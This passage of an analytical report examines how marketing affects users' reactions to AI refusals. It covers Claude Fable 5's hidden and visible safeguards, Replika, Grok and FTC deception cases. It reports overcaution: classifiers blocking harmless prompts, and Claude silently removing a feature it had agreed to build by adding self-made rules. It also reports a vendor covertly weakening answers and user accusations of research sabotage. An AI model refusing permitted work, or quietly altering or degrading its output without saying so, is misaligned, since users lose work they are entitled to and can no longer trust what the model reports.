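| Frontier AI development | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | No | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations |

The two estimates have different denominators, so adding them or dividing one by the other gives no meaningful result. The 5% figure also includes requests that the classifiers were right to catch. This means that at most 5% of sessions contained a false alarm, but we can't tell from the figure what share of the alarms were false.

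### The hidden restriction

Ready (2026), a developer whose small travel company trains some of its own models, made an early complaint in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Ready pointed out that a user who got a poor answer about such a model couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable or the restriction had taken effect. Ready also mistook Anthropic's 0.03% figure, which was a share of traffic, for a share of developers.

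The critics were reacting to a paragraph in a document. Few, if any, can have been reacting to a weakened answer they had received, because the backlash began within hours of the launch and nobody could have recognised the restriction's effects. In Oliver's model, disconfirmation requires a perceived performance to compare with the expectation, and these critics had not perceived one. The dispute is therefore better evidence about trust in a vendor than about disappointment with a product.

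Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics saw a breach of the basic expectation that a tool either does what the user asks or tells the user that it won't. An open refusal would have met this expectation, so it isn't an expectation of compliance. It may come partly from the announcement, in which Anthropic promised a notice whenever one of the other classifiers intervened, but the critics Goldman quotes don't mention that promise.

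Three critics of Anthropic's policy wrote about access and power. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for the same research in which it meant to hinder others. All three could have said the same if Anthropic had launched Fable without any advertising. The blogger mkotlikov came closer to a customer's complaint about value for money in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, subtitled "Premium rates for degraded output". Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

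Goldman reports that AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the criticism. Their involvement suggests that framing could matter in a way the four-step argument leaves out. People who choose a vendor for its emphasis on safety presumably expect some refusals and may tolerate them well, but they may also expect unusual candour. If so, presenting a company as the responsible one would make them react less strongly to an open refusal and more strongly to a concealed one. No study has tested this, and the critics' words support it only indirectly.

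#### The reversal

Anthropic changed its policy late on 10 June. It explained the decision through its developer account, ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers calling the model from their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It then rewrote the relevant passage of its *System Card* (2026) and listed the change at the front.

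Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports the company's two reasons. Its terms of service already forbid customers from building competing AI systems with Claude, and it doesn't want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips and software.

Anthropic removed the concealment but kept the restriction, so later reactions roughly indicate which one people had objected to. Willison (2026) welcomed the change in a second post but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Lambert had already distinguished the two on launch day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepting the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and condemning the hidden one. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert credited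 the company with a quick correction but said it hadn't fully repaired the broken trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, also thought the aim of the restriction was legitimate and the concealment was a serious mistake.

Replies to the announcement were more divided. One developer called visible fallbacks "the right call", while another wrote, "If I wanted an answer from Opus, I'd ask OPUS." Concealment probably caused most of the anger among people who write about AI for a living. Some ordinary users cared more about losing access, which the reversal did not restore.

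Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, which therefore has to be broader. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it catches fewer harmless requests, and it takes less time to build. Anthropic disclosed the restriction, as users had demanded, but warned that doing so would bring more false alarms, and so more over-refusal, for a while.

This account doesn't rule out the commercial motive for hidden restrictions implied by Oliver's model, but it shows that a vendor can choose the same design for other reasons. The episode also gives other vendors an incentive not to disclose their restrictions. Critics knew about this one only because Anthropic had published it, and a company that had disclosed nothing might have avoided the dispute.

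### Fallbacks that users could see

The visible classifiers drew more familiar complaints, some of which contrast the restriction with what was promised. The Verge's *Fable won't answer basic biology questions* contrasted Anthropic's praise for the model's skill in biology with the model's tendency to pass high-school-level questions to Opus 4.8. This is close to the third step of the marketing argument, although it comes from a news report rather than a disappointed customer.

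Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, gathered examples from users. Mike Famulare, who models the spread of disease at an institute within the Gates Foundation, found that practically every session on his account fell back to Opus at the first message, including one where he typed only "hello!" The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

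These people had some warning, because Anthropic had told everyone to expect some false alarms. But an average of less than 5% of sessions is a poor guide for a biologist. Suppose 4% of users work on biology, all their sessions fall back, and nobody else's do. If everyone uses the model equally often, the average is 4%, although the rate is 100% for the biology users and zero for everyone else.

Outside testers found a similar concentration. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic wrote, well down the announcement, that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus for the time being, but a biologist who read only the opening paragraphs would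 have expected occasional interruptions.

Computer scientist Rob Patro's complaint about Fable shows how hard it is to trace an expectation to its source. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to plan the translation of salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity, into another programming language. The classifier immediately flagged the request and offered Opus 4.8 instead. Patro had already translated several other programs fairly smoothly, mostly with Opus models.

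The older tool was still available, so Patro was no worse off than the month before. Calling the new model useless makes more sense as disappointment with something that was supposed to be better. Stripe's code migration, which Anthropic advertised at the launch, was also a large rewriting job and might have raised Patro's hopes. Patro's own success with earlier Claude models might have raised them too, and it is the only source of expectations Patro describes when introducing the task.

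Anthropic accepts that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work. The US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos on 12 June, and the company withdrew both models. When it brought Fable back some weeks later, it acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, it defended the original biology filters in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* as a deliberate tradeoff against potentially catastrophic misuse.

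### Accusations of sabotage

The hidden restriction lasted about two days, but users were still suspicious five months later. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a wave of complaints in late November. The developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Many users in a Reddit thread agreed and suspected Anthropic of hindering competitors.

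Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when users ask for them. However, it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, so the model is roughly as capable as Opus 5.5 at those tasks. The model lacks the skill because the vendor decided it should, which blurs the distinction between "can't" and "won't".

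Another complaint came from Jake Kozloski, whose company runs a dating service. Kozloski wanted filters for race and estimated IQ. He said that Claude agreed to build the feature, then removed it without telling him by adding rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone. Arbus attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. If that is right, users mistook a fault in the model's training for a policy. Kozloski's customers might have welcomed the removal, and several people who read the complaint objected to the product itself.

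Arbus also remarked that people were sharing screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card. The June disclosure had evidently become part of what some users expected from Claude. Once a vendor has admitted to secretly weakening answers, users can suspect that any mediocre answer was weakened on purpose. The owner of the lettings agency might once have blamed a weak letter about rent arrears on the software's ability. After reading about Fable, the owner might wonder whether someone had made it weak deliberately. That suspicion can arise without any advertising, and it is likely to make the owner angrier.

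### Columns, polls and app ratings

Users also complained during the summer about refusals by Claude models other than Fable. In *I used to love Claude*, a column for Android Authority, Grush (2026) describes a plan for a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused to help, even after Grush explained that the work was fiction. When Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude helped without comment.

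Grush found the inconsistency worse than the refusal. It may well be worse, because users can't learn to expect a refusal if the same request succeeds one day and fails another. Grush's expectations seem to have come from long use, since Grush describes Claude in the column as having felt like a collaborative partner. Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards on all its models to reassure the government. This is still a guess, and the stricter classifier Anthropic described was for Fable 5, which isn't among the models that gave Grush the most trouble.

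The column included a reader poll with 168 votes. 36% said Claude had become far too preachy and pushed back too hard, 14% had run into a problem only once or twice, 39% had had no problems, and 11% chose "other". People with a grievance are more likely to click on an article about it and to vote, so the poll is not good evidence that half of Claude's users had noticed a change.

A poll can greatly overstate how many users have had trouble with refusals if those users are more likely to vote. Suppose that 1,000 users see a poll, and 100 of them have had trouble. If 45 of those 100 vote, but only 45 of the other 900 do, half of the voters will have had trouble, compared with 10% of everyone who saw the poll.

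App ratings have the same weakness, and an update makes it worse by giving unhappy users a reason to write on the same day. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), from the anonymous website The AI Downside, links a steep fall in the Google Gemini app's rating to stricter filters in late August. Neither Google nor an established news outlet seems to have confirmed the filter change, so the episode adds nothing reliable to the evidence from Claude.

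### Replika and the feature it had sold

In the disputes over Claude, the vendor limited the use of abilities it had advertised. The maker of Replika, a companion app, restricted something closer to the advertised product itself. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected that the app exposed children to unsuitable replies and threatened its maker with fines of up to $21.5 million. Soon afterwards, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, users found that some Replikas refused to take part in erotic role-play, while others changed the subject or evaded flirtatious questions. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that Eugenia Kuyda, the company's founder, said the filter had been in preparation long before the Italian order.

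Kuyda also denied breaking a promise. "We never promised any adult content," Kuyda told Reuters in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), adding that customers had learned to elicit conversations that the app wasn't originally built for. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, contradicted this in the same article, saying that sexting and role-play were part of the business model.

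Most of the evidence supports Rodichev. Vice reported in January 2023 that social-media advertisements for the app offered flirting, role-play and risqué pictures. The company also charged for romantic and sexual role-play. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Replika AI chatbot allegedly engages in sexual harassment, including toward minors* describes later research in which users said that the chatbot had "teased" them with the prospect of more intimate conversations if they subscribed. Such a promise probably makes users expect compliance more strongly than a billboard does, because the assistant makes it to a particular person, about a particular request, just before payment.

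Users reacted with grief as well as anger. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reported that they were mourning companions whom the filters had "lobotomized". Andrew McCarroll, who had started using Replika with his wife's approval while she was ill, used the same word in the Reuters story and added, "The person I knew is gone." In the remarks quoted there, he describes losing someone and doesn't accuse the company of false advertising.

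Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School later reached a similar interpretation in a 2024 working paper, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. They studied the removal of erotic role-play as a natural experiment and also ran experiments of their own. They found that users felt their companion's identity had changed, and that this feeling predicted both mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. Users seem to have compared the new version with the companion they had known. An advertisement may have brought them to the app, but by February 2023 many had months of conversation to compare with the filtered replies.

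Of these cases, Replika still fits the marketing argument best, since the company had sold the feature, took it away and met a strong reaction. It is unclear how much selling the feature added to that reaction. People would probably have resented losing a companion's affection even if they had discovered it by accident, as Kuyda claimed they had. In late March 2023 the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. This treated earlier customers as having a claim that newer ones lacked, which fits the idea that users' sense of what they have paid for lasts longer than their predictions about the product.

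### Grok and demands for more refusals

Grok is a counter-case because xAI had marketed it partly as refusing less than its rivals. In the first days of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly undressed. Much of the protest came from people in the pictures and from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Within a week, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers.

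The women in the photographs had bought nothing from xAI and had no expectations of the product that a refusal could disappoint. They were harmed because the software did what its users asked. Oliver's model is about buyers' satisfaction, so it leaves out anyone harmed by a compliant assistant. A vendor that set its assistant's refusal rate by measuring customer satisfaction would also leave them out.

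The later restriction also took away part of what subscribers had paid for, which was a chatbot with few filters. According to the marketing argument, they had more reason than most to feel cheated. Press coverage concentrated on the victims and the regulators, so there is no good record of how many subscribers felt that way. The case therefore can't show whether the word "unfiltered" made the new limits harder to accept.

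### Why the cases can't isolate the marketing

None of these disputes allows a comparison between users who differed only in the marketing they saw. Anthropic didn't release a second version of Fable with the same classifiers and a more modest announcement. Replika's decision in March 2023 divided its users by the date they joined, but the earlier users had not only seen a different offer but also used and lost a feature that the later users never had.

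These disputes also had several causes at once. Anthropic launched Fable with large claims, a higher price and stricter filters on the same day. Replika's users had seen advertisements, paid for subscriptions and grown attached to a companion that changed without notice. People may also complain simply because a product suddenly gets worse. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026 Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code, and many developers complained that it had got worse, although refusals weren't the issue. Voters on Chatbot Arena gave refusals low marks, usually without knowing which company's model had refused, which also suggests that people can dislike a restriction even when marketing hasn't influenced them.

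The people in these disputes are also unusual. By Anthropic's estimate, the hidden restriction would have affected fewer than one organisation in a thousand, but those organisations employ researchers with large audiences and a professional interest in the subject. A lettings agent whose assistant refuses to write a letter has no such audience and will probably write it themselves. Case reports therefore contain a lot about restrictions on AI research and erotic role-play but very little about over-refusal in ordinary office work, the target of most advertising for "AI employees".

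Vendors could study how marketing affects reactions to refusals using records that many of them already keep. A company that advertises online can often tell which advertisement brought in a subscriber. It could then compare how often subscribers cancel after their first refusal, depending on whether they responded to an advertisement promising "unfiltered answers" or to one with a plainer description. No vendor appears to have published such a comparison.

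## Consumer-protection cases on exaggerated AI claims

A regulator can make vendors justify their advertising claims, even though vendors may keep their advertising records private. In the United States, that regulator is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in section 5 of the FTC Act. Its cases bear on the first step of the argument, that marketing makes a promise. Its legal test also touches on the second step, because the test depends on what an advertisement would lead a buyer to believe. Refusals hardly feature in these cases, and the case described in most detail here, against a company called Air AI, was largely about promises of income.

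### The test for deception

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three conditions that an advertisement or sales practice must meet to be deceptive:

1. It contains a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or how they use the product.

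The FTC doesn't have to show that an advertisement actually misled anyone. It also considers the advertisement as a whole, and accurate text may not make up for a false headline because reasonable people may read only the headline.

Advertisers aren't liable for every strange reading of an advertisement. The letter quotes a 1963 decision that selling Danish pastry baked in America isn't deceptive just because some people believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable without being the most common one. It is enough for an advertisement to mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if it has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable if either is false.

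The word "employee" is ambiguous about whether the software will refuse requests, so it doesn't explain well why buyers in general would expect obedience. In a deception case, however, that ambiguity could count against the seller if enough owners of small firms reasonably took "AI employee" to mean software that will do any lawful office task. The FTC judges targeted advertising by its effect on a reasonable member of the target group, so it would judge an advertisement aimed at these owners from their point of view.

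Silence about refusals is harder to challenge than a false claim. An omission is misleading only if it leaves uncorrected a false impression created by the seller's words or by the sale itself, so sellers can often lawfully omit useful information. In one case, the FTC dismissed a complaint against sellers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaskans had made the goods by hand. A case against a sales page that doesn't mention refusals would probably need similar evidence that buyers take the silence to mean the assistant never refuses. The experiments on product descriptions don't provide that evidence, since they didn't directly test what people expected an assistant to agree to do.

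Selling a product for a particular purpose implies that it is fit for that purpose. If a vendor sold an agent specifically for lettings correspondence, and it declined to write most letters about rent arrears, the FTC could argue that the sale itself was misleading, regardless of the slogan.

Materiality is usually the easiest condition to meet. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and one of its plain-language guides lists performance, features, safety, price and effectiveness as examples of what matters to buyers. The FTC also takes consumers' preferences as given, so if buyers prefer an assistant that refuses less, the agency doesn't have to decide whether that preference is wise.

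### Evidence and puffery

Sellers must also have evidence for any objective claim before they publish it, whether they state the claim or imply it. The FTC (1984) calls this evidence a "reasonable basis". A seller who writes "tests prove" needs at least the tests mentioned. If an advertisement doesn't refer to particular evidence, the amount required depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

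A claim can be true and still break the law if the vendor had no evidence for it when making it. If a vendor advertises that its agent completes 95% of office tasks and only tests this afterwards, a good result doesn't undo the violation, although it may persuade the FTC not to bring a case. Similarly, a vendor that implied its assistant would accept any ordinary request would first need to test how often it declines harmless ones.

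The rule doesn't cover *puffery*, which means obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Whether a claim counts as puffery depends on context. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that this was puffery, but the FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. "Stop Hiring Humans" on an otherwise empty billboard is an instruction that hardly anyone would treat as a statement of fact. The slogan would be harder to defend as puffery beside a detailed comparison of the software with a human worker, of the kind Air AI made.

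### What Air AI promised and allegedly delivered

Air AI, a company based in Phoenix, Arizona, sold business coaching together with software for sales and customer-service calls. The FTC sued it on 25 August 2025, along with five related companies and its owners, Caleb Maddix, Ryan O'Donnell and Thomas Lancer. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the defendants had taken roughly $19 million from customers through deceptive marketing since at least February 2023. The Access Card, a package of coaching and software, cost $15,000 to $30,000. Licences to use the AI and resell it to other businesses cost up to $100,000.

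According to the complaint, Air AI advertised that its AI could "do the entire job of a full time agent" without having to be trained, managed or motivated. The company also claimed it could hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes, remember everything and take actions in more than 5,000 applications. In a marketing video, the company compared the AI with an "Average Rep" who takes holidays, loses motivation and needs a manager. It claimed that the AI worked around the clock, always had a great attitude and required "zero management", and that a customer could hire 100,000 of them at the tap of a button.

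This advertising makes a fuller claim about replacing human workers than Artisan's billboards did. It also comes closer to promising compliance, since a salesperson who always has a great attitude and never needs managing would presumably follow instructions. But the advertising quoted in the complaint doesn't promise that the AI would carry out every instruction.

The FTC alleged that some Access Card customers never got the conversational AI. For others, it often could not place calls to businesses, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately. Customers had to script an answer to every potential question, which made the product nearly impossible to use.

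One licence holder spent months trying to create a test agent for a building company, which wanted it to answer questions about floor plans and book meetings. The agent read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers to questions the script didn't cover. He concluded that he couldn't show it to the building company.

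The FTC was describing unreliable software when it wrote that this agent "would not stick to the script", though the phrase sounds like unwillingness. Inventing an answer is different from declining to give one on grounds of safety or policy. All the product failures in the complaint concern tasks the AI could not do, or could not do reliably.

### How much of the case was about money

Most of the FTC's complaint against Air AI concerns promises about earnings and refunds. The company allegedly told prospective buyers that one licence holder had brought in $450,000 in the first 30 days, and that referring a single large business could pay a million dollars a month. Its marketing also suggested that a client with ten AI agents would earn the licence holder about $10,000 a year. At that rate, a client would need 12,000 agents to bring in a million dollars a month. The FTC believed that most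 licence holders were unable to resell the software to anyone.

The refund guarantees made paying these prices seem safe. In one contract, Air AI promised Access Card buyers their money back if they hadn't made at least double the price within six months, and in some licence contracts it offered to buy the licence back for any reason. The FTC alleged that Air AI very rarely paid. In August 2024 O'Donnell told several customers by email that the owners were "completely out of cash", but the company allegedly went on selling licences.

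The balance of the case is clearest from the four counts, which are the separate legal charges.

| Count | Law | Main allegations | Does it cover how well the AI worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FTC Act, section 5 | False or unsubstantiated earnings claims | No |
| 2 | FTC Act, section 5 | False refund guarantees | No |
| 3 | Telemarketing Sales Rule | Misrepresented performance, refund terms or earnings | Yes, among other things |
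| 4 | Business Opportunity Rule | Missing disclosure documents, misstated earnings, unpaid refunds | No |

The complaint's section on false earnings claims and refund guarantees has 19 numbered paragraphs, while about eight describe the conversational AI's advertised abilities and its failures. The FTC called the claims about those abilities "overblown", but it did not make them a separate count under section 5. It included them in the telemarketing count, which covers only the Access Card. The case is therefore a weak precedent for the idea that advertising an AI as a replacement for staff is deceptive in itself. A seller that made the same claim without promising earnings or refunds would have faced a much shorter complaint, or perhaps none.

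### The settlement, and what nobody decided

The defendants at first contested the case, filing an answer with affirmative defences on 31 December 2025, according to the FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026* (2026). By early February they had signed a proposed settlement, which the FTC's *Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026) describes as resolving everything in dispute. The court entered the order on 31 March 2026.

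The order includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 of it because the defendants couldn't pay. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026), they had 60 days to pay and the suspension depends on their having described their finances accurately. The order bans them from selling business opportunities, making false claims about any goods or services, and making earnings claims without adequate evidence. They must also keep business records and submit sworn compliance reports for 20 years.

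The case ended without a trial, so no judge or jury decided whether the AI failed as often as the FTC alleged. In a complaint, the FTC asserts that it has reason to believe the defendants are breaking the law, and a settlement doesn't turn that belief into a finding. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) blurred this distinction in a note on the case, listing the accusations under the heading "FTC's ruling", although the agency had only filed a lawsuit and asked the court for a restraining order.

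The size of the losses is uncertain. The FTC put individual losses at up to $100,000 in its complaint but at up to $250,000 in its press release about the lawsuit. DLA Piper repeated the larger figure.

### Rytr and other cases

The FTC's case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, involved the opposite problem of a product that was too willing to comply. The agency alleged in 2024 that subscribers could use it to generate false customer reviews. A final order that December banned the company from offering any AI service that writes reviews or testimonials, which in effect required Rytr to refuse even requests for honest ones.

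A year later, on 22 December 2025, the FTC set the order aside by a vote of 2–0. It concluded that the original complaint did not show a violation of section 5 and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". In the 2025 order, the FTC reasoned that since Rytr had not broken the law, the ban did not benefit consumers.

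The decision removes some pressure on US vendors to build refusals into their products, but it doesn't give them more freedom to exaggerate. The FTC said in the same announcement that it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do.

The original action against Rytr was part of Operation AI Comply, five cases that the FTC announced in September 2024. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that FTC staff described three of the five as familiar business-opportunity schemes. Promises of income also dominated later cases. In January 2026, a court entered agreed orders against Growth Cave, which the FTC had accused of deception in selling business opportunities and a credit repair system. *Operation AI Comply*, an article on the public-relations trade site Everything-PR, observes that the largest judgments in this set of cases, against Growth Cave and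 Air AI, concerned earnings promises rather than the accuracy of the product.

Some other cases are closer to ordinary advertising for assistants. The FTC has acted over DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" and an accuracy claim by Workado. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, and Italian regulators examined DeepSeek's warnings about false output. The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own review body, reviewed Microsoft's claims for Copilot. Its conclusions influence advertisers, but the FTC does not have to follow them. These disputes were about competence, meaning how well the software worked or how far people could rely on it.

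None of the cases described here was about an undisclosed refusal. But these are only a selection, and regulators may have taken up the issue in other cases.

### The 2026 proposal on steered outputs

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that is much more relevant to refusals. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's output contrary to their reasonable expectations, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI act. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the policy targets output that serves undisclosed objectives instead of those users ask for or reasonably expect.

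Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier FTC initiatives on AI largely concerned claims about capabilities. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reads the new theory as extending deception from false statements about a product to how the company designs and optimises the model. On that reading, a vendor could deceive its customers without publishing a false advertisement, because the relevant expectations could come from people's general assumptions about how AI tools work.

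Most safety refusals would probably be unaffected. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC sees no issue with blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. Wrong answers that result from real technical limits don't violate section 5 on their own, but understating how often a system makes mistakes could. An assistant that openly declines to write a rent letter for a lettings agency has over-refused, but the agency's owner can see that it has, and the assistant hasn't presented a distorted answer as its best one.

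A hidden restriction is more vulnerable to a claim of deception. Anthropic disclosed the one in Claude Fable 5 only in the system card, and most users would not have guessed its purpose, which was not to prevent illegal content or cyberattacks. Anthropic stopped concealing the restriction three weeks before the FTC published its proposal, which is mainly about accuracy and ideology, so it is uncertain whether the agency would treat such a safeguard as deceptive.

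Companies could protect themselves by being open about what they do. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), the FTC accepts that truthful statements can shape what users expect. But a brief mention may not be enough, because a disclosure must be more prominent the further the company's conduct is from what a user would otherwise assume, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*. If a vendor's marketing shaped those assumptions, one that advertised few filters would need a more prominent disclosure than one that advertised caution.

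The proposed statement carries less authority than a rule. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that it creates no new legal obligations by itself and indicates how the FTC intends to apply its existing test. The FTC (2026) took public comments until 31 July. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that the text was too vague to be useful and that constitutional protections for speech limit what the agency can enforce. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* called the theory "fairly aggressive" and noted that it came from an administration otherwise trying to reduce AI regulation. The FTC wrote the statement because President Trump ordered it to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws, so the statement may not show how the agency would handle an ordinary complaint about refusals.

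| Case or policy | Main concern | Could not, or would not? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air AI | Earnings, refunds and faulty software | Could not | Settlement; no trial |
| Growth Cave | Business opportunities and credit repair | Neither | Agreed court orders |
| Rytr | Software that could write false reviews | Neither; it was too willing | FTC set its own order aside |
| 2026 proposal | Output steered towards undisclosed aims | Would not, where a vendor secretly weakens answers | Proposal, open to comment until 31 July |

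### What enforcement can prove

A settlement shows that a regulator thought a claim was misleading and that the seller chose to agree to terms rather than continue the case. A decision after a trial would show more, because someone independent would have weighed the evidence, but it still wouldn't measure what users expected. The legal question is whether an advertisement was likely to mislead reasonable people, and the FTC can often answer it by reading the advertisement, without surveys or testimony about how consumers understood the claim.

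The law also defines harm differently from the theory of disappointed expectations. A buyer suffers legal injury if the deception led them to choose a product they would otherwise not have chosen. Suppose the owner of the lettings agency is furious when the assistant refuses to write the rent letter, but would have bought it even if the advertisement had been honest. The fourth step of the argument predicts this anger, but the owner has suffered no injury under the legal definition. Another owner who would have bought a rival product after seeing an honest advertisement has been injured, even if the refusal doesn't especially bother them. Counting enforcement cases would therefore be a poor way to estimate how strongly marketing affects reactions to refusals.

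Regulators also choose which cases to bring. Air AI's customers allegedly lost tens of thousands of dollars each, and many complained in public, leaving 78 one-star reviews on Trustpilot against three positive ones. A user whose assistant refuses to write a letter loses only a few minutes, so a shortage of cases about refusals would be unsurprising even if refusals disappointed a great many people.

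Cases could still produce useful evidence. If the FTC and a vendor disagreed about what an advertisement implied, they might commission a survey of how buyers understood it. That survey would test the second step directly, probably with better questions about compliance than researchers have asked.

### An agent that does "whatever you ask"

In a hypothetical case, a vendor advertises an agent to small firms with the slogan "It does whatever you ask". A safety classifier reroutes 5% of sessions to a weaker model, and users aren't told when this happens. The vendor discloses the fallback in its usage policy but not on its sales page.

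The FTC would first ask how a reasonable small-business owner would understand the slogan. No reasonable owner would expect the agent to help with fraud, so the FTC would reject that reading, just as it rejected the idea that "Danish pastry" must be made in Denmark. A more plausible reading is that the agent will do any lawful office task, using the model the vendor advertises.

A survey could show how many people read the slogan that way. Suppose 200 owners see the slogan and 200 see a plain description of the same product. If 70 in the first group (35%) and 40 in the second (20%) expect the agent to do any lawful task at full strength, the slogan would account for about 15 percentage points. The FTC's letter doesn't specify how large a "significant minority" must be, so the two sides would argue about whether 15 points was enough.

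That belief may be hard to prove false, because a rerouted session still produces an answer and the vendor could argue that the agent did what the user asked. The claim would be more clearly false if the agent refused outright. When the fallback is silent, the vendor misleads customers by implying that they always get the advertised product. Charging extra for the stronger model could strengthen that implication.

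The 5% figure may also sound smaller than it is. If fallbacks occurred at random and a customer had 20 sessions a month, the chance of at least one fallback would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so nearly two thirds of such customers would have one within a month. In practice fallbacks tend to cluster by subject, as they did with Fable 5. If the vendor advertised specifically to lettings agents, and the classifier flagged most letters about arrears, the relevant rate would be the one for lettings agents.

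The FTC would have a good argument that the slogan is material, because it is an express claim about the central feature of an agent, doing things for people. The vendor can rebut the presumption of materiality with evidence, and might cite Kireyev and Vitorino's finding that proprietary models kept larger market shares although they refused more often. But customers who stay with a product because its answers are better might still have picked a different one, or paid less, had they known about the fallbacks.

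The vendor would also have needed a reasonable basis for the slogan before publishing it. The obvious place to look for one is its own records, which contain the 5% figure. A vendor that had never measured its fallbacks would also fail this test, because the rule requires evidence in advance.

### The seller's best defences

The vendor's first defence would be puffery, which is a reasonable argument. People say that a good assistant will do whatever you ask without meaning it literally, and a short slogan on a billboard gives nobody a specific fact to rely on. The defence weakens as the surrounding claims become more precise. If the slogan appeared on a page promising that the agent "handles every tenant email from start to finish", it would start to look like a summary of a factual claim, much as "electronic miracle" did for the antenna.

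The vendor would also rely on its published terms, with some support from the FTC's letter. Fine print can be an acceptable place for a qualification "of only limited relevance", and a fallback that affects one session in twenty might count as that. In one contest promotion, the text corrected a possibly misleading headline because people had to read the text to enter. A vendor could make the same argument if every new customer had to read about the fallback before paying, but not if it merely linked to a usage policy, since reasonable buyers often don't read such documents.

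Publishing the terms can even help the FTC, because a vendor that describes the fallback in its policy can hardly deny knowing about it. The FTC will presume that leaving the fallback out of the advertisement was material if the vendor knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need the information to evaluate the product.

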